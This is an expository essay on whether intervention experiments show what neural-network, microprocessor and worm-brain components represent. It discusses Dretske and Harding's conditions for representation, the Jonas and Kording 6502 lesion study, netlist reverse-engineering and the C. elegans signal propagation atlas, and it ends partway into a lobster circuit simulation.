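# From Knowing What a Component Causes to Knowing What It Represents

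## Causing and representing

To represent something is to stand for it. A nerve cell may stand for an edge in the visual field, and a pattern of numbers inside a language model may stand for the fact that the subject of a sentence is plural. Neuroscientists make such claims about brains, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks for the mechanisms inside trained neural networks, make them about machines. Both groups usually support their claims by changing a part of the system and observing how its behaviour changes. These experiments show what the part causes. Long before there were language models, philosophers of mind were arguing about whether such experiments also show what the part stands for.

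Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists could record all the activity in a brain, at any level of detail and during any task, and could also change that activity with unlimited precision. Geiger and colleagues cite many works, from one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1975 to a 2017 study of a microprocessor, according to which the scientists would still have much to do before they could explain thought and behaviour. The scenario is a fantasy for brains, but it is more or less the normal situation for artificial neural networks, since a researcher can read and overwrite every number in the network, limited only by the available computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the position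 of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will, and add that understanding still remains elusive.

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr published a scheme that helps to locate what is missing. It describes information-processing machines at three levels. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns which representations the machine uses and which steps lead from input to output. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. Two calculators may both add while one works in binary and the other in decimal digits, and either method could run on relays or on silicon. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, the implementation level of a neural network is almost fully known. It is matrix multiplication on known hardware. The algorithmic level is less well understood,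 and Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) place the question of how a mechanism encodes information about its environment at that level.

### Interventions and probes

A component is any part of a system that a researcher can change separately from the rest, such as a transistor or a neuron. In an intervention, the researcher sets a component to a chosen value from outside and observes what changes downstream. For example, someone might rig a thermostat's sensor to read 10 degrees and hear the boiler start. An ablation, which neuroscientists call a lesion, is an intervention that removes a component or fixes it at a neutral value. Pulling out the thermostat's sensor would be an ablation.

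A neural network processes its input in layers, and the hidden state is the list of numbers it holds at one layer while processing an input. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but a toy example is (0.2, −1.0, 0.7). A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers, treated as one quantity. With weights of 1, 2 and 0, the toy hidden state has the value 0.2 − 2.0 + 0 = −1.8 along that direction. Directions also count as components, and they are often the interesting ones, because many researchers suspect that networks spread a single property of the input over many neurons.

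An interchange intervention replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. A researcher might run a language model on "The men with the children", record the value along some direction, and write that value into a second run on "The man with the children", changing nothing else. If the model now continues with "wave" where it would have continued with "waves", the direction affects whether the verb is singular or plural. An advantage of this method is that the component only takes values it takes on real inputs, whereas an ablation may push the network into a state it would never otherwise enter.

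A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from a network's hidden state, without changing the network. To build one for grammatical number, the researcher collects hidden states from a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest.

### A fuse and a fuel gauge

Removing the fuse from a lighting circuit turns the lights off, and putting it back turns them on again. This is very clear evidence that the fuse affects the lights, but it would be absurd to conclude that the fuse represents light. It doesn't represent anything, because it is just a piece of wire that carries current until there is too much of it.

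How much a component controls is a poor guide to whether it represents anything. If you take the needle off a car's fuel gauge, the car drives exactly as before, at least until the tank runs dry. The needle has far less influence on the car than the fuse has on the lights, yet its position is about the petrol in the tank. The needle can also be wrong about the petrol, whereas even a defective fuse isn't wrong about anything. If the float in the tank sticks, for example, the needle may stand at half when the tank is empty.

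In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, Dretske (1984) uses the gauge as one example to introduce representational systems, which he defines as any systems whose job is to indicate the state of something else. Tachometers and doorbells qualify, and Dretske admits that the definition is undemanding.

When a gauge shows that a tank is half full, the position of the needle is the vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, here that the tank is half full, and it can be true or false in a given case. A vehicle misrepresents when it is in the state that means P but P is false. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that their field uses the word "feature" for both vehicle and content, sometimes meaning a direction in a network and sometimes a property of the input,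 such as positive sentiment. The problem is more than verbal, because finding the direction that matters and finding out what it represents are separate tasks, and an experiment can complete the first without starting the second.

### Three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into tests for language models. A component represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the component could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

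The information condition is cheap. Smoke carries information about fire. The gauge meets the condition because the needle moves with the fuel, but the fuse meets it too, since a melted fuse is good evidence of an overload. In a network, a probe does the measuring. Let Z be the property, say singular or plural, and h the hidden state. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

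where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, a score that grows as the probe gives less probability to the right answer, cannot fall below H(Z | h). So H(Z) minus the loss is a floor on the information. If half the sentences are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the hidden state carries at least 0.8 bits about number.

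*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing only meant carrying information, nothing special would prevent language models from representing the world. That is true, but nothing would prevent many other things from representing it either. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note that by this standard a heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunshine.

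The fuse fails the requirement of use because the lighting doesn't depend on the information the fuse carries about overloads. If someone replaces the fuse with thick copper wire, the lights work just as well, even though the copper survives overloads and so carries no information about them. The driver does depend on the fuel gauge, and if its needle is clamped at full, the car will eventually stop on the road. Dretske illustrates the difference with a picture of a black horse that covers a hole in the wall. The picture has a real effect, but a picture of a white cow would have covered the hole equally well. A representation helps explain behaviour only if it has its effect through the properties that make it a representation.

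Information can also be present without being useful to the system. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form so tangled that it takes several further stages of processing to extract. Other states hold relevant information in an easily readable form but have no effect on anything, and a successful probe cannot rule out this possibility.

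The verdict on the fuse depends on the task. If the task is to protect the wiring from fire, the copper wire fails at it, and the fuse looks slightly like a crude detector of current. The resemblance is only slight because no other part of the circuit uses the melted wire as a sign of overload; the melting is itself the protection. Harding accepts this relativity and stipulates the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a task-relative criterion gives up generality, which makes explanations worse.

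The third condition is needed because carrying information does not by itself make misrepresentation possible. Baker and colleagues imagine a person in prism glasses, which flip the image entering the eyes, so that the person reaches left for things that lie to the right. The visual system seems to have misrepresented where things are, even though its states carry as much information about the scene as they would without the glasses. Similarly, a fuel gauge whose dial a mechanic has mounted upside down gives wrong readings but carries as much information about the fuel level as before. Dretske goes further in a 1988 passage quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, where he says that a system's power to get things right gives it "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get them wrong.

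*Representation in large language models* drops the condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a list of criteria for identifying representations can omit it. That may be reasonable advice for identifying representations, but anyone who explains a model's mistake by an internal error still has to say what it would mean for a component to be wrong.

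### What an intervention can test

Of the three conditions, use is the one that interventions are suited to test. Harding's test is to ablate the information about a property, leave all other information in place, and check that the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the ablation removes information about grammatical number, the two should move towards 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might well be damage, but it would not be evidence that the component carried information about number.

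Both halves of the recipe are difficult. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information, so the ablation has to prevent every plausible probe from recovering it. The same hidden state also usually carries information about many properties. An ablation aimed at number might damage the model's information about which noun is the subject, and that damage, rather than the loss of number information, would then explain the even split between "is" and "are". Harding proposes training probes for the other properties as well and checking that their predictions don't change. Since one could always check more properties, the evidence that the model uses the information comes in degrees.

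Researchers can test whether a component carries information without intervening on it, using only records of its states and the right labels. To test whether it misrepresents something, they must intervene and also know things that the intervention can't tell them. In Harding's invented example, BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because some component represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher pushes the component towards the state that goes with nouns and sees whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does, the explanation gains support. But the researcher can count the changed answer as an improvement only by already knowing that "waltzes" is a noun in this sentence and having fixed the task as judging grammar, neither of which an intervention on BERT can supply.

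Baker and colleagues conclude that showing a component's causal role does not necessarily settle what it represents. Their example is a cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cell could equally be representing an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture, and silencing it would have the same effects whichever description is right. To help decide between such descriptions, Harding recommends choosing inputs that have some of the candidate properties but not others. Where no such inputs exist, Harding is prepared to say that the content may be indeterminate.

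### Is content anything beyond causal role?

Philosophers disagree about whether that leftover question has a separate answer. On one view, it doesn't, because a component's content is just its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Daniel Dennett gave an early version of this view in 1978, and several recent writers on language models favour a related one, conceptual role semantics. The view is attractive because if a component has the same relations to inputs and outputs as the variable "the subject is plural" has in a correct description of the algorithm, it is hard to see what else the component would need in order to mean that. Geiger and colleagues spell out the idea using causal abstraction, a formal account of when a detailed system carries out a simpler algorithm. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings.

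This view has trouble accounting for error, as Geiger and colleagues themselves point out. Suppose a network follows a simple rule on every input except one, where a component goes into the wrong state and the network gives the wrong answer. A second rule, identical except that it includes the exception, describes the network perfectly, and by that rule nothing went wrong. To say that the component misrepresented the input, we therefore need a reason to prefer the less accurate description. The simpler rule might predict behaviour better, or a larger system might treat the odd answer as a mistake and correct it.

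The same difficulty has long been known as the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a mental state that means *dog*. If the state means *dog* because dogs cause it, then it should mean *dog or fox*, since a fox in bad light causes it too, and applying it to the fox would not be an error. A well-placed microelectrode can also cause the state, but nobody thinks the state means *microelectrode*. One early proposal was to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. This excludes the electrode, but even in good light the causes include the image of the dog on the retina, and the state is supposed to be about the dog, not the image.

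The opposing view is that content needs something more than causal role, but its defenders disagree about what. Some look for the right relation to the world. Others appeal to function. On their view, a needle at half misrepresents an empty tank because the gauge is there to show the fuel level. For Nicholas Shea, the internal states must stand in relations to the world that the system can exploit, must interact in an algorithm, and must do both in the service of a task. Processes such as natural selection and learning explain why such systems exist. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also appeals to function, and argues that a serious theory must explain how a state comes to have one determinate content when it stands in causal and statistical relations to so many things. None of these proposals is generally accepted. Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*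 that function theories have an advantage in explaining error, but they have the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects what its present thoughts are about.

Geiger and colleagues take a position in between. They accept a purely causal account of what it is to carry out an algorithm, but they think that understanding representations only through their causal role will not be enough to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training.

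The choice between the two views affects what an experimenter should look for. If two identical gauges are connected, one to a petrol tank and the other to a water tank, every intervention on the needle and wiring gives the same result in both, but the needles represent different things. A defender of causal roles can answer by extending the role to include the tank, as some versions of the theory do, but the experimenter then has to study the gauge's surroundings as well as its parts. On a historical theory, even this may not be enough, because two systems with the same parts and present surroundings could still differ in what selection or training shaped them to do.

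## A microprocessor whose transistors were removed one at a time

An engineered machine is a good place to test what interventions can reveal, because people already know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip from a 1970s games console, as if it were an unfamiliar animal. On a project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that they hoped to escape a circular problem in which researchers need good brain data to test their methods of analysis, but need tested methods to tell whether the data are any use.

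Jonas and Kording modeled their experiment on Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, a critique of molecular biology. Lazebnik suggests that biologists faced with a radio would obtain many identical ones, shoot them with metal particles at short range, and note which damaged component went with which fault. For him, understanding the radio would mean being able to repair it. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) makes a similar joke, in which a neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those with a bad picture, and finds that the damage overlaps on the video card. A computer does need its video card to show a picture, but knowing this doesn't explain how the card works.

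### The chip

The chip is the MOS 6502, which, along with its close variant the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Computer System. The Visual6502 team, a group of enthusiasts, had dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced every connection to produce a wiring diagram of 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording call this diagram a full connectome, the term for a complete map of a nervous system. Each transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one controls whether current flows between the other two. A simulator built from the diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal.

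"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" sets out in advance what a satisfying answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. It keeps the numbers it is working on in eight-bit stores called registers, and one of these, the accumulator, receives the results of arithmetic. An arithmetic unit adds numbers with a chain of one-bit adders. Each adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this description as undergraduates. The question was whether neuroscience, given unlimited data, would lead anyone to this description.

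### Donkey Kong transistors

To ablate a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced its input high, so that the switch stayed on throughout the run. They then checked whether the system got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors it drew all three. For 1,560 it drew none. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The four figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

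"Removed" is a loose word for this procedure, because each transistor was stuck on rather than taken out. Forcing it off instead might have stopped a different set of games. "No effect" is also generous, since it means only that a first picture appeared. A chip that drew the opening screen and then got the score wrong would still have been counted as unaffected.

Jamming any one of some of the 186 transistors stops only *Donkey Kong* from starting. The other two games start normally, and because the simulation is deterministic, this happens every time. Calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" is correct as a causal claim but wrong as an account of their function. The 6502 went on sale in 1975, six years before *Donkey Kong* existed, so its designers can't have included a transistor for the game. Everything specific to the game is in the program on the cartridge. Each transistor does some small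 job, such as helping to add two bits.

Suppose that jamming a certain transistor blocks the carry from the seventh bit of the adder to the eighth, and that of the three games tested, only *Donkey Kong* adds numbers large enough to need that carry before it draws its first frame. The transistor is then necessary for starting *Donkey Kong*, but also for any other program that adds such large numbers, including one that calculates income tax. The experiment correctly shows a difference between the three games, but it is a mistake to treat that difference as a description of the transistor. Jonas and Kording therefore expect that such findings would not carry over to other games.

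### What the recordings showed

Jonas and Kording also analysed the chip without disturbing it. Neuroscientists often describe a cell by its tuning curve, a graph of how strongly the cell responds to different values of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, added up the spikes in the 100 time steps before each pixel of *Space Invaders*, and plotted the totals against the pixel's brightness. A small number of transistors were much more active before pixels of some brightnesses than others, and some of the curves had the smooth single peak that neuroscientists look for. The chip's design shows that none of the five transistors they present as examples is directly connected with the pixel's brightness. The most likely explanation is that both the brightness and the transistors' activity change from one stage of the game to another. In the terms of the previous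 section, these transistors carry information about brightness that nothing in the machine uses.

Larger-scale measurements also resembled those from biology. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over patches of the chip, they found rhythms that differed from patch to patch, with a spread of frequencies similar to that in brains. The chip's rhythms are a side effect of its computation and have no function, although neuroscientists have proposed that similar rhythms in brains help regions communicate. Correlations between transistors were also misleading. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them would switch together.

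Granger causality did somewhat better. It is a statistical method for finding out which of several signals influences which. To test whether region X influences region Y, a researcher predicts Y from its own past, then predicts it again from the past of both, and compares the sizes of the errors:

G(X→Y) = ln(σ²₁ / σ²₂),

where σ²₁ is the variance of the error without X and σ²₂ the variance with X. If knowing X's past halves the variance, G is ln 2, or about 0.69, and if X is no help, G is zero. In the version that Jonas and Kording used, both predictions also take account of the other regions.

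They applied it to the averaged activity of five places on the chip: two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator. Some of the results match the design, such as the decoder's effect on the status bits and the registers' effect on the accumulator. But in *Donkey Kong* the method indicated that the two parts of the decoder communicate, when they work independently. This is plausibly because both parts respond to the same instructions, so the activity of one helps predict the activity of the other. In *Pitfall* it indicated that the accumulator has no influence on the registers, although copying a number from the accumulator into a register is one of the chip's basic operations. Without the design, an investigator could not have told the correct results from the wrong ones. Even if all the results had been correct, they would have shown only that one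 region affects another, not what the first region passes on.

The best result came from dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few underlying signals behind the activity of many units. Jonas and Kording approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors during *Space Invaders* as weighted sums of six signals, none of which could go below zero. They then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip they already knew. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the clock's second phase, which runs opposite to the first. A third tracked the line that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it. All of these are important parts of the design. But the method didn't label the curves it produced. The labels came from engineers' knowledge of the chip, and a researcher studying a brain would have no comparable list of known signals. Jonas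 and Kording had also chosen the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and it is hard to judge interpretability without some idea of the answer.

### One byte with several meanings

Even a correct wiring diagram, with every register and adder labelled, would not show what the numbers in the registers represent. For example, the byte 41 in hexadecimal (0100 0001 in binary) has at least three readings. As an ordinary binary number, it is 65, because 4 × 16 + 1 = 65. In ASCII, the common code for text, it is the capital letter A. As a 6502 instruction, it is an exclusive-or, which compares the accumulator with a byte from memory bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever the two differ. Any byte could be an instruction, because the 6502 does something in response to each of the 256 possible bytes, as the table on the NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* page shows.

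Flipping the third bit from the left changes the byte from hexadecimal 41 to 61. If the byte was a number, it changes from 65 to 97. If it was a letter, a capital A becomes lowercase. If it was an instruction, the program now adds where it used to take an exclusive-or. The intervention and its immediate effect on the memory cell are the same in all three cases, and only the later effects differ.

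Tracing the byte's effects downstream reveals a good deal about what it represents. Whether it is an instruction depends on the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. floooh (2019) observes in *cycle stepped 6502* that a branch is essentially an ordinary load into this register, so that the next instruction comes from a different place in memory. The chip executes our byte if the program counter reaches its address, but the byte is data if another instruction loads it. It can also be both at different times, as when a program adds up its own bytes to check for copying errors and so treats the same 41 as a number during the check and as an instruction afterwards.

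Causal facts can also show which number a byte stands for. The 6502 has a decimal mode in which the adder treats a byte's two hexadecimal digits as decimal ones. In that mode the byte 41 counts as forty-one, and adding 9 gives 50. In the normal mode it counts as sixty-five, and adding 9 gives 4A, which is seventy-four. One status bit determines the mode, and an investigator can read or change it. Finding out whether the byte stands for a number or a letter takes a longer search, because adding 1 turns 41 into 42 whether that means 66 or B. The investigator has to follow the byte to the routine that displays it, which either works out the digits 6 and 5 or looks up the shape of an A.

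But suppose a programmer meant to keep score in decimal and forgot to switch on decimal mode. The score should go from 41 to 50, but the byte becomes 4A. A complete causal history of what the chip did with the byte contains nothing that makes this a mistake. It is a mistake only because the program was meant to keep a decimal score. Similarly, if the chip is in a measuring instrument, whether 65 is a temperature or a speed depends on which sensor is connected to it, as with the identical gauges on the petrol tank and the water tank. Wider causal facts can therefore settle how the machine treats the byte, but they have to include the sensor to settle what the byte is about, and probably the programmer as well to settle whether it is wrong.

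The example also suggests why the ablations were so unlikely to reveal content. In a processor, the vehicle is usually a temporary state rather than a permanent part. The same eight cells of a register may hold the letter A at one moment and a score a few millionths of a second later, so no transistor stands for the letter, and jamming one of the register's transistors disrupts both. To learn what a state does, an experimenter has to overwrite it at a particular moment in a particular program, which is closer to an interchange intervention than to a lesion.

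### Were the experiments too crude?

One complaint about the study is that the games are far too coarse as behaviours. Even the start of *Pitfall* uses much of the chip, and the simulation covered only the start because it was too slow for real play and had no joystick. Jonas and Kording grant most of this. They write that the ablations could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. For example, if a program only adds pairs of numbers, a transistor whose loss spoils only the sums that need a carry is very likely part of the carry circuit. Ablation can therefore be informative, but the investigator has to know beforehand that addition is one of the operations worth isolating. Jonas and Kording likewise remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them.

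Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* says that chips tend either to run or to crash, whereas losing neurons is more likely to change behaviour subtly. That makes lesions more informative in brains than in chips. Harding's test of use depends on how the output gets worse, so it needs more detail than whether a picture appears. Jonas and Kording could have measured finer outcomes even on the chip, for instance by comparing the frames it drew, but they did not.

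Some neuroscientists rejected the comparison altogether. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, part of the audience at an MIT workshop told Jonas that he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", because brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and because a chip runs any program it is given while in a brain "the software is the hardware". The second point weakens the Donkey Kong example. A general-purpose chip could not have had a transistor dedicated to one game, whereas learning changes a brain's connections and might well produce neurons dedicated to one skill. Artificial neural networks resemble brains in this respect, since training stores what they learn in their connections. The chip is therefore poor evidence that dedicated parts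 are rare. It is still good evidence that a selective lesion does not prove that a part is dedicated, because lesions to the chip had selective effects even though it has no dedicated parts.

Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory took the other side, telling Science News that the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field believed. In a later essay, *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador propose that the way to recover a brain's design may be to ask how a genome must specify it, rather than to take the brain apart. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, published in 2017 like the chip study, uses that study in asking whether examining processors is the best way to discover the processes that run on them, and argues for starting with careful study of behaviour. Both proposals use information from outside the mechanism, and the byte example showed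 why an investigator needs such information.

Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), who map real nervous systems, argue in *Connectomes* that nobody could make meaningful progress in reverse-engineering a microprocessor without a detailed wiring diagram, and that neuroscience has long been trying to reverse-engineer brains without one. They describe connectomes as necessary but not sufficient. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They had the complete diagram and say that their study would have been impossible without it, but they complained that they had no good way of getting from the diagram to the design.

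### From gates back to a design

In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had already taken an algorithm for sorting neurons into types and run it on the part of the 6502 that contains the registers X, Y and S. Using only the transistors' positions and connections, it separated the clocked transistors that hold stored bits from those that mostly serve as inverters, and identified another group that connects the registers to a shared data line. These groups match the original schematics, but nobody could work out from them that the chip follows instructions.

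Engineers who want to know what is inside a chip they did not design have better methods. They start from a netlist, an unlabeled list of gates and connections. *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ et al., 2026) describes how they divide this "sea of gates" into groups, identify the modules, recover the algorithms and finally make sense of the whole. They rely heavily on knowing how people build chips. For example, the eight bits of a register usually have similar wiring, so storage cells whose wiring resembles nothing else probably belong to the control logic. One method for encryption chips resembles a lesion study. It introduces faults into storage cells and sorts the cells by the effects, assuming that faults in control and in data do different kinds of damage. But the investigators already know that the chip encrypts and that it has control and data parts, which is the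 sort of knowledge Jonas and Kording withheld from themselves.

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) automates much of this work. The system cuts a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of a group of related storage cells. Language models rewrite each piece as short, readable code, and a separate program either proves that the code behaves identically to the original or returns an example where the two differ. Other agents merge the pieces. A copy of the gates would pass this proof, so a rewrite counts as a success only if it also eliminates more than 60% of the basic logical operations, for example by replacing a chain of gates with "counter + 1".

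The method succeeded on 17 of 21 pairings of a language model with a circuit, compared with 6 when the model received the entire netlist at once. It recovered a small working processor of 1,648 gates in all three attempts, and an earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386 processor in one of two attempts. The method also worked on a public design that Efe and colleagues had altered in four places, so the models weren't simply reproducing published designs. The choice of where to divide the netlist mattered a great deal. On two test circuits, every other division the researchers tried failed, even when the checking program tested each piece.

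Nobody seems to have repeated this on the 6502 itself. The published version would need some adaptation, because it handles circuits with a single clock and the 6502 uses a two-phase clock. Still, the results make the pessimism of 2017 look dated about structure. Given the right assumptions about how people build digital circuits, researchers can recover registers, counters and arithmetic from unlabelled gates.

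The proof does not establish what a circuit's variables mean. In one recovered circuit, the language model named one variable "phase" and another "shift_en", short for "shift enable", but the proof would have held with any other names because it covers only behaviour. Behaviour also doesn't determine a single description. *RTLREX* (2026) points out that the same function can be written in equivalent forms, such as an algebraic expression or a table of cases. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) therefore requires more than matching inputs and outputs. Under its definition, a good description must also preserve the way the circuit computes the function and be more compact than a simulation of the entire system. This rules out many descriptions but does not determine what the variables should be called.

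In another experiment, Efe and colleagues gave the gates false labels, so that an AND gate might appear as an OR gate, and tested whether an attacker with only the wiring could work out the true functions. On a circuit of 43 gates, 379 different assignments of functions to labels passed their screening by random simulation. The true one produced the most compact code of the nine they tried, but only narrowly. Someone with a working copy of the chip could identify the functions by applying voltages to the gates and measuring the outputs. Jonas and Kording note that the techniques for reconstructing a brain's wiring diagram don't yet reveal what each synapse does to the signals that pass through it.

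## Worm and fly brains with complete wiring diagrams

A brain's wiring diagram leaves out more than a processor's does, because transistors are all the same kind of switch, while neurons differ. A synapse, the contact through which one neuron signals to another, may excite or inhibit the receiving neuron, strongly or weakly, and the diagram does not always show which. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test of how much this matters, because it has only about 300 neurons and biologists published a map of all its synapses in 1986.

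A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect. It doesn't by itself show what happens elsewhere in the brain when a particular neuron becomes active, and knowing that effect still leaves open what the activity represents. With a car's fuel gauge, the first kind of knowledge is that a wire runs from the float in the tank to the dial, the second is that more current in the wire moves the needle to the right, and the third is that a needle at half means half a tank of petrol. For decades, worm researchers had a complete wiring diagram but only scattered knowledge of how the neurons affect one another. Since 2023 they have had measurements of these effects for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head.

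### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with light. Each neuron also contained a protein that glows more brightly when calcium in the cell rises, which is a sign of activity. The researchers held a worm still under a microscope, stimulated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and filmed the others. Thirty seconds later they moved on to another neuron. After up to 40 minutes with each of 113 worms, they had data on 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. (The effect of neuron A on neuron B counts separately from the effect of B on A.)

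For each pair they measured whether the second neuron's activity rose or fell, by how much and how quickly. The basic score is the change in brightness divided by the resting brightness, so a cell that goes from 100 units to 120 scores 0.2. To describe the timing, they calculated a kernel k, which converts the activity x of the stimulated neuron into the activity y of the responding one:

y(t) = ∫ k(s) x(t − s) ds.

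Here k(s) is how strongly the first neuron's activity s seconds ago affects the second neuron now. A kernel that peaks early and dies away describes a fast, brief effect.

Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. The data ruled out a meaningful response for some of the other pairs and were inconclusive for many. Of the reliable effects, 11% were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because a neuron's activity can't visibly fall unless the neuron was already active. The effects include indirect ones. If neuron A excites C and C excites B, then A affects B even if no synapse joins A and B.

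Randi and colleagues then asked whether the wiring diagram would have predicted the results. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed no effect. To allow for indirect routes, the researchers simulated the whole network, taking the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression. The predictions fitted the measured responses worse than a constant guess at the average would have. When the researchers instead fitted the strengths and signs to the data, using only connections on the map, the fit improved but was still poor. Signs are hard to predict partly because a neuron can release chemicals with opposite effects. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but its overall effect is to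 excite AIY because it also releases another.

Neurons can also signal without synapses by releasing neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A map of synapses doesn't show these signals. To find out how much they matter, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other chemicals from their storage packets. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected in the mutants, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring. The clearest result came from the neuron RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all weak. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to RID, but all three responded strongly in ordinary worms, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

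A search through all the data found 53 pairs with a reliable effect in ordinary worms and reliably no effect in the mutants. These pairs are candidates for purely "wireless" signalling, and their signals were about as fast as the others. More pairs probably signal wirelessly, because the search would miss any that failed the strict tests or that communicate by both routes. There is reason for caution about all of these numbers, because the engineered worms' signalling may be abnormal. Their movement was sluggish even before they were immobilised, at about 0.02 millimetres a second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

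### What the laser leaves out

According to one entry in the atlas, stimulating the neuron AVER activates the neuron AVAR. Earlier work had linked both neurons to backward movement. The entry would be the same whether AVER's activity represented an obstacle ahead, a command to reverse, or the fact that the worm was already reversing.

In the experiment, a laser activated neurons in an immobilized worm, with no obstacle present. Suppose the laser hits a neuron that normally responds to a smell. If the neuron's activity represents the smell, the worm has briefly misrepresented its surroundings. If the neuron only passes on excitation and represents nothing, no error has occurred, yet the recordings from the other neurons could be identical. The laser plays the same role as the microelectrode in the disjunction problem.

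Recordings from moving worms supply some of the missing information. Scientific American describes how Steven Flavell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues followed more than 150 neurons while worms wiggled, fed and reacted to stimuli. Such recordings show which events accompany a neuron's activity, and so what that activity carries information about. They can't by themselves distinguish a command to reverse from a signal that the worm is reversing, since both would coincide with reversals. As a check on their method, Randi and colleagues put the light-sensitive protein into the AVA neurons of freely crawling worms and found that light made these worms reverse more often than ordinary ones. That counts against the idea that AVA merely registers reversals. But AVA's activity could still mean several things, including "obstacle ahead", because a worm responding to an apparent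 obstacle would also back away.

### Why the same wiring allows different activity

The worm's wiring diagram has a deeper problem than its missing neuropeptides, as a simulation of a much smaller circuit shows. In the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells, three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about once every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions of one neuron, five of another and six of the third, which makes 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could take five different strengths and the other three could take six, which makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

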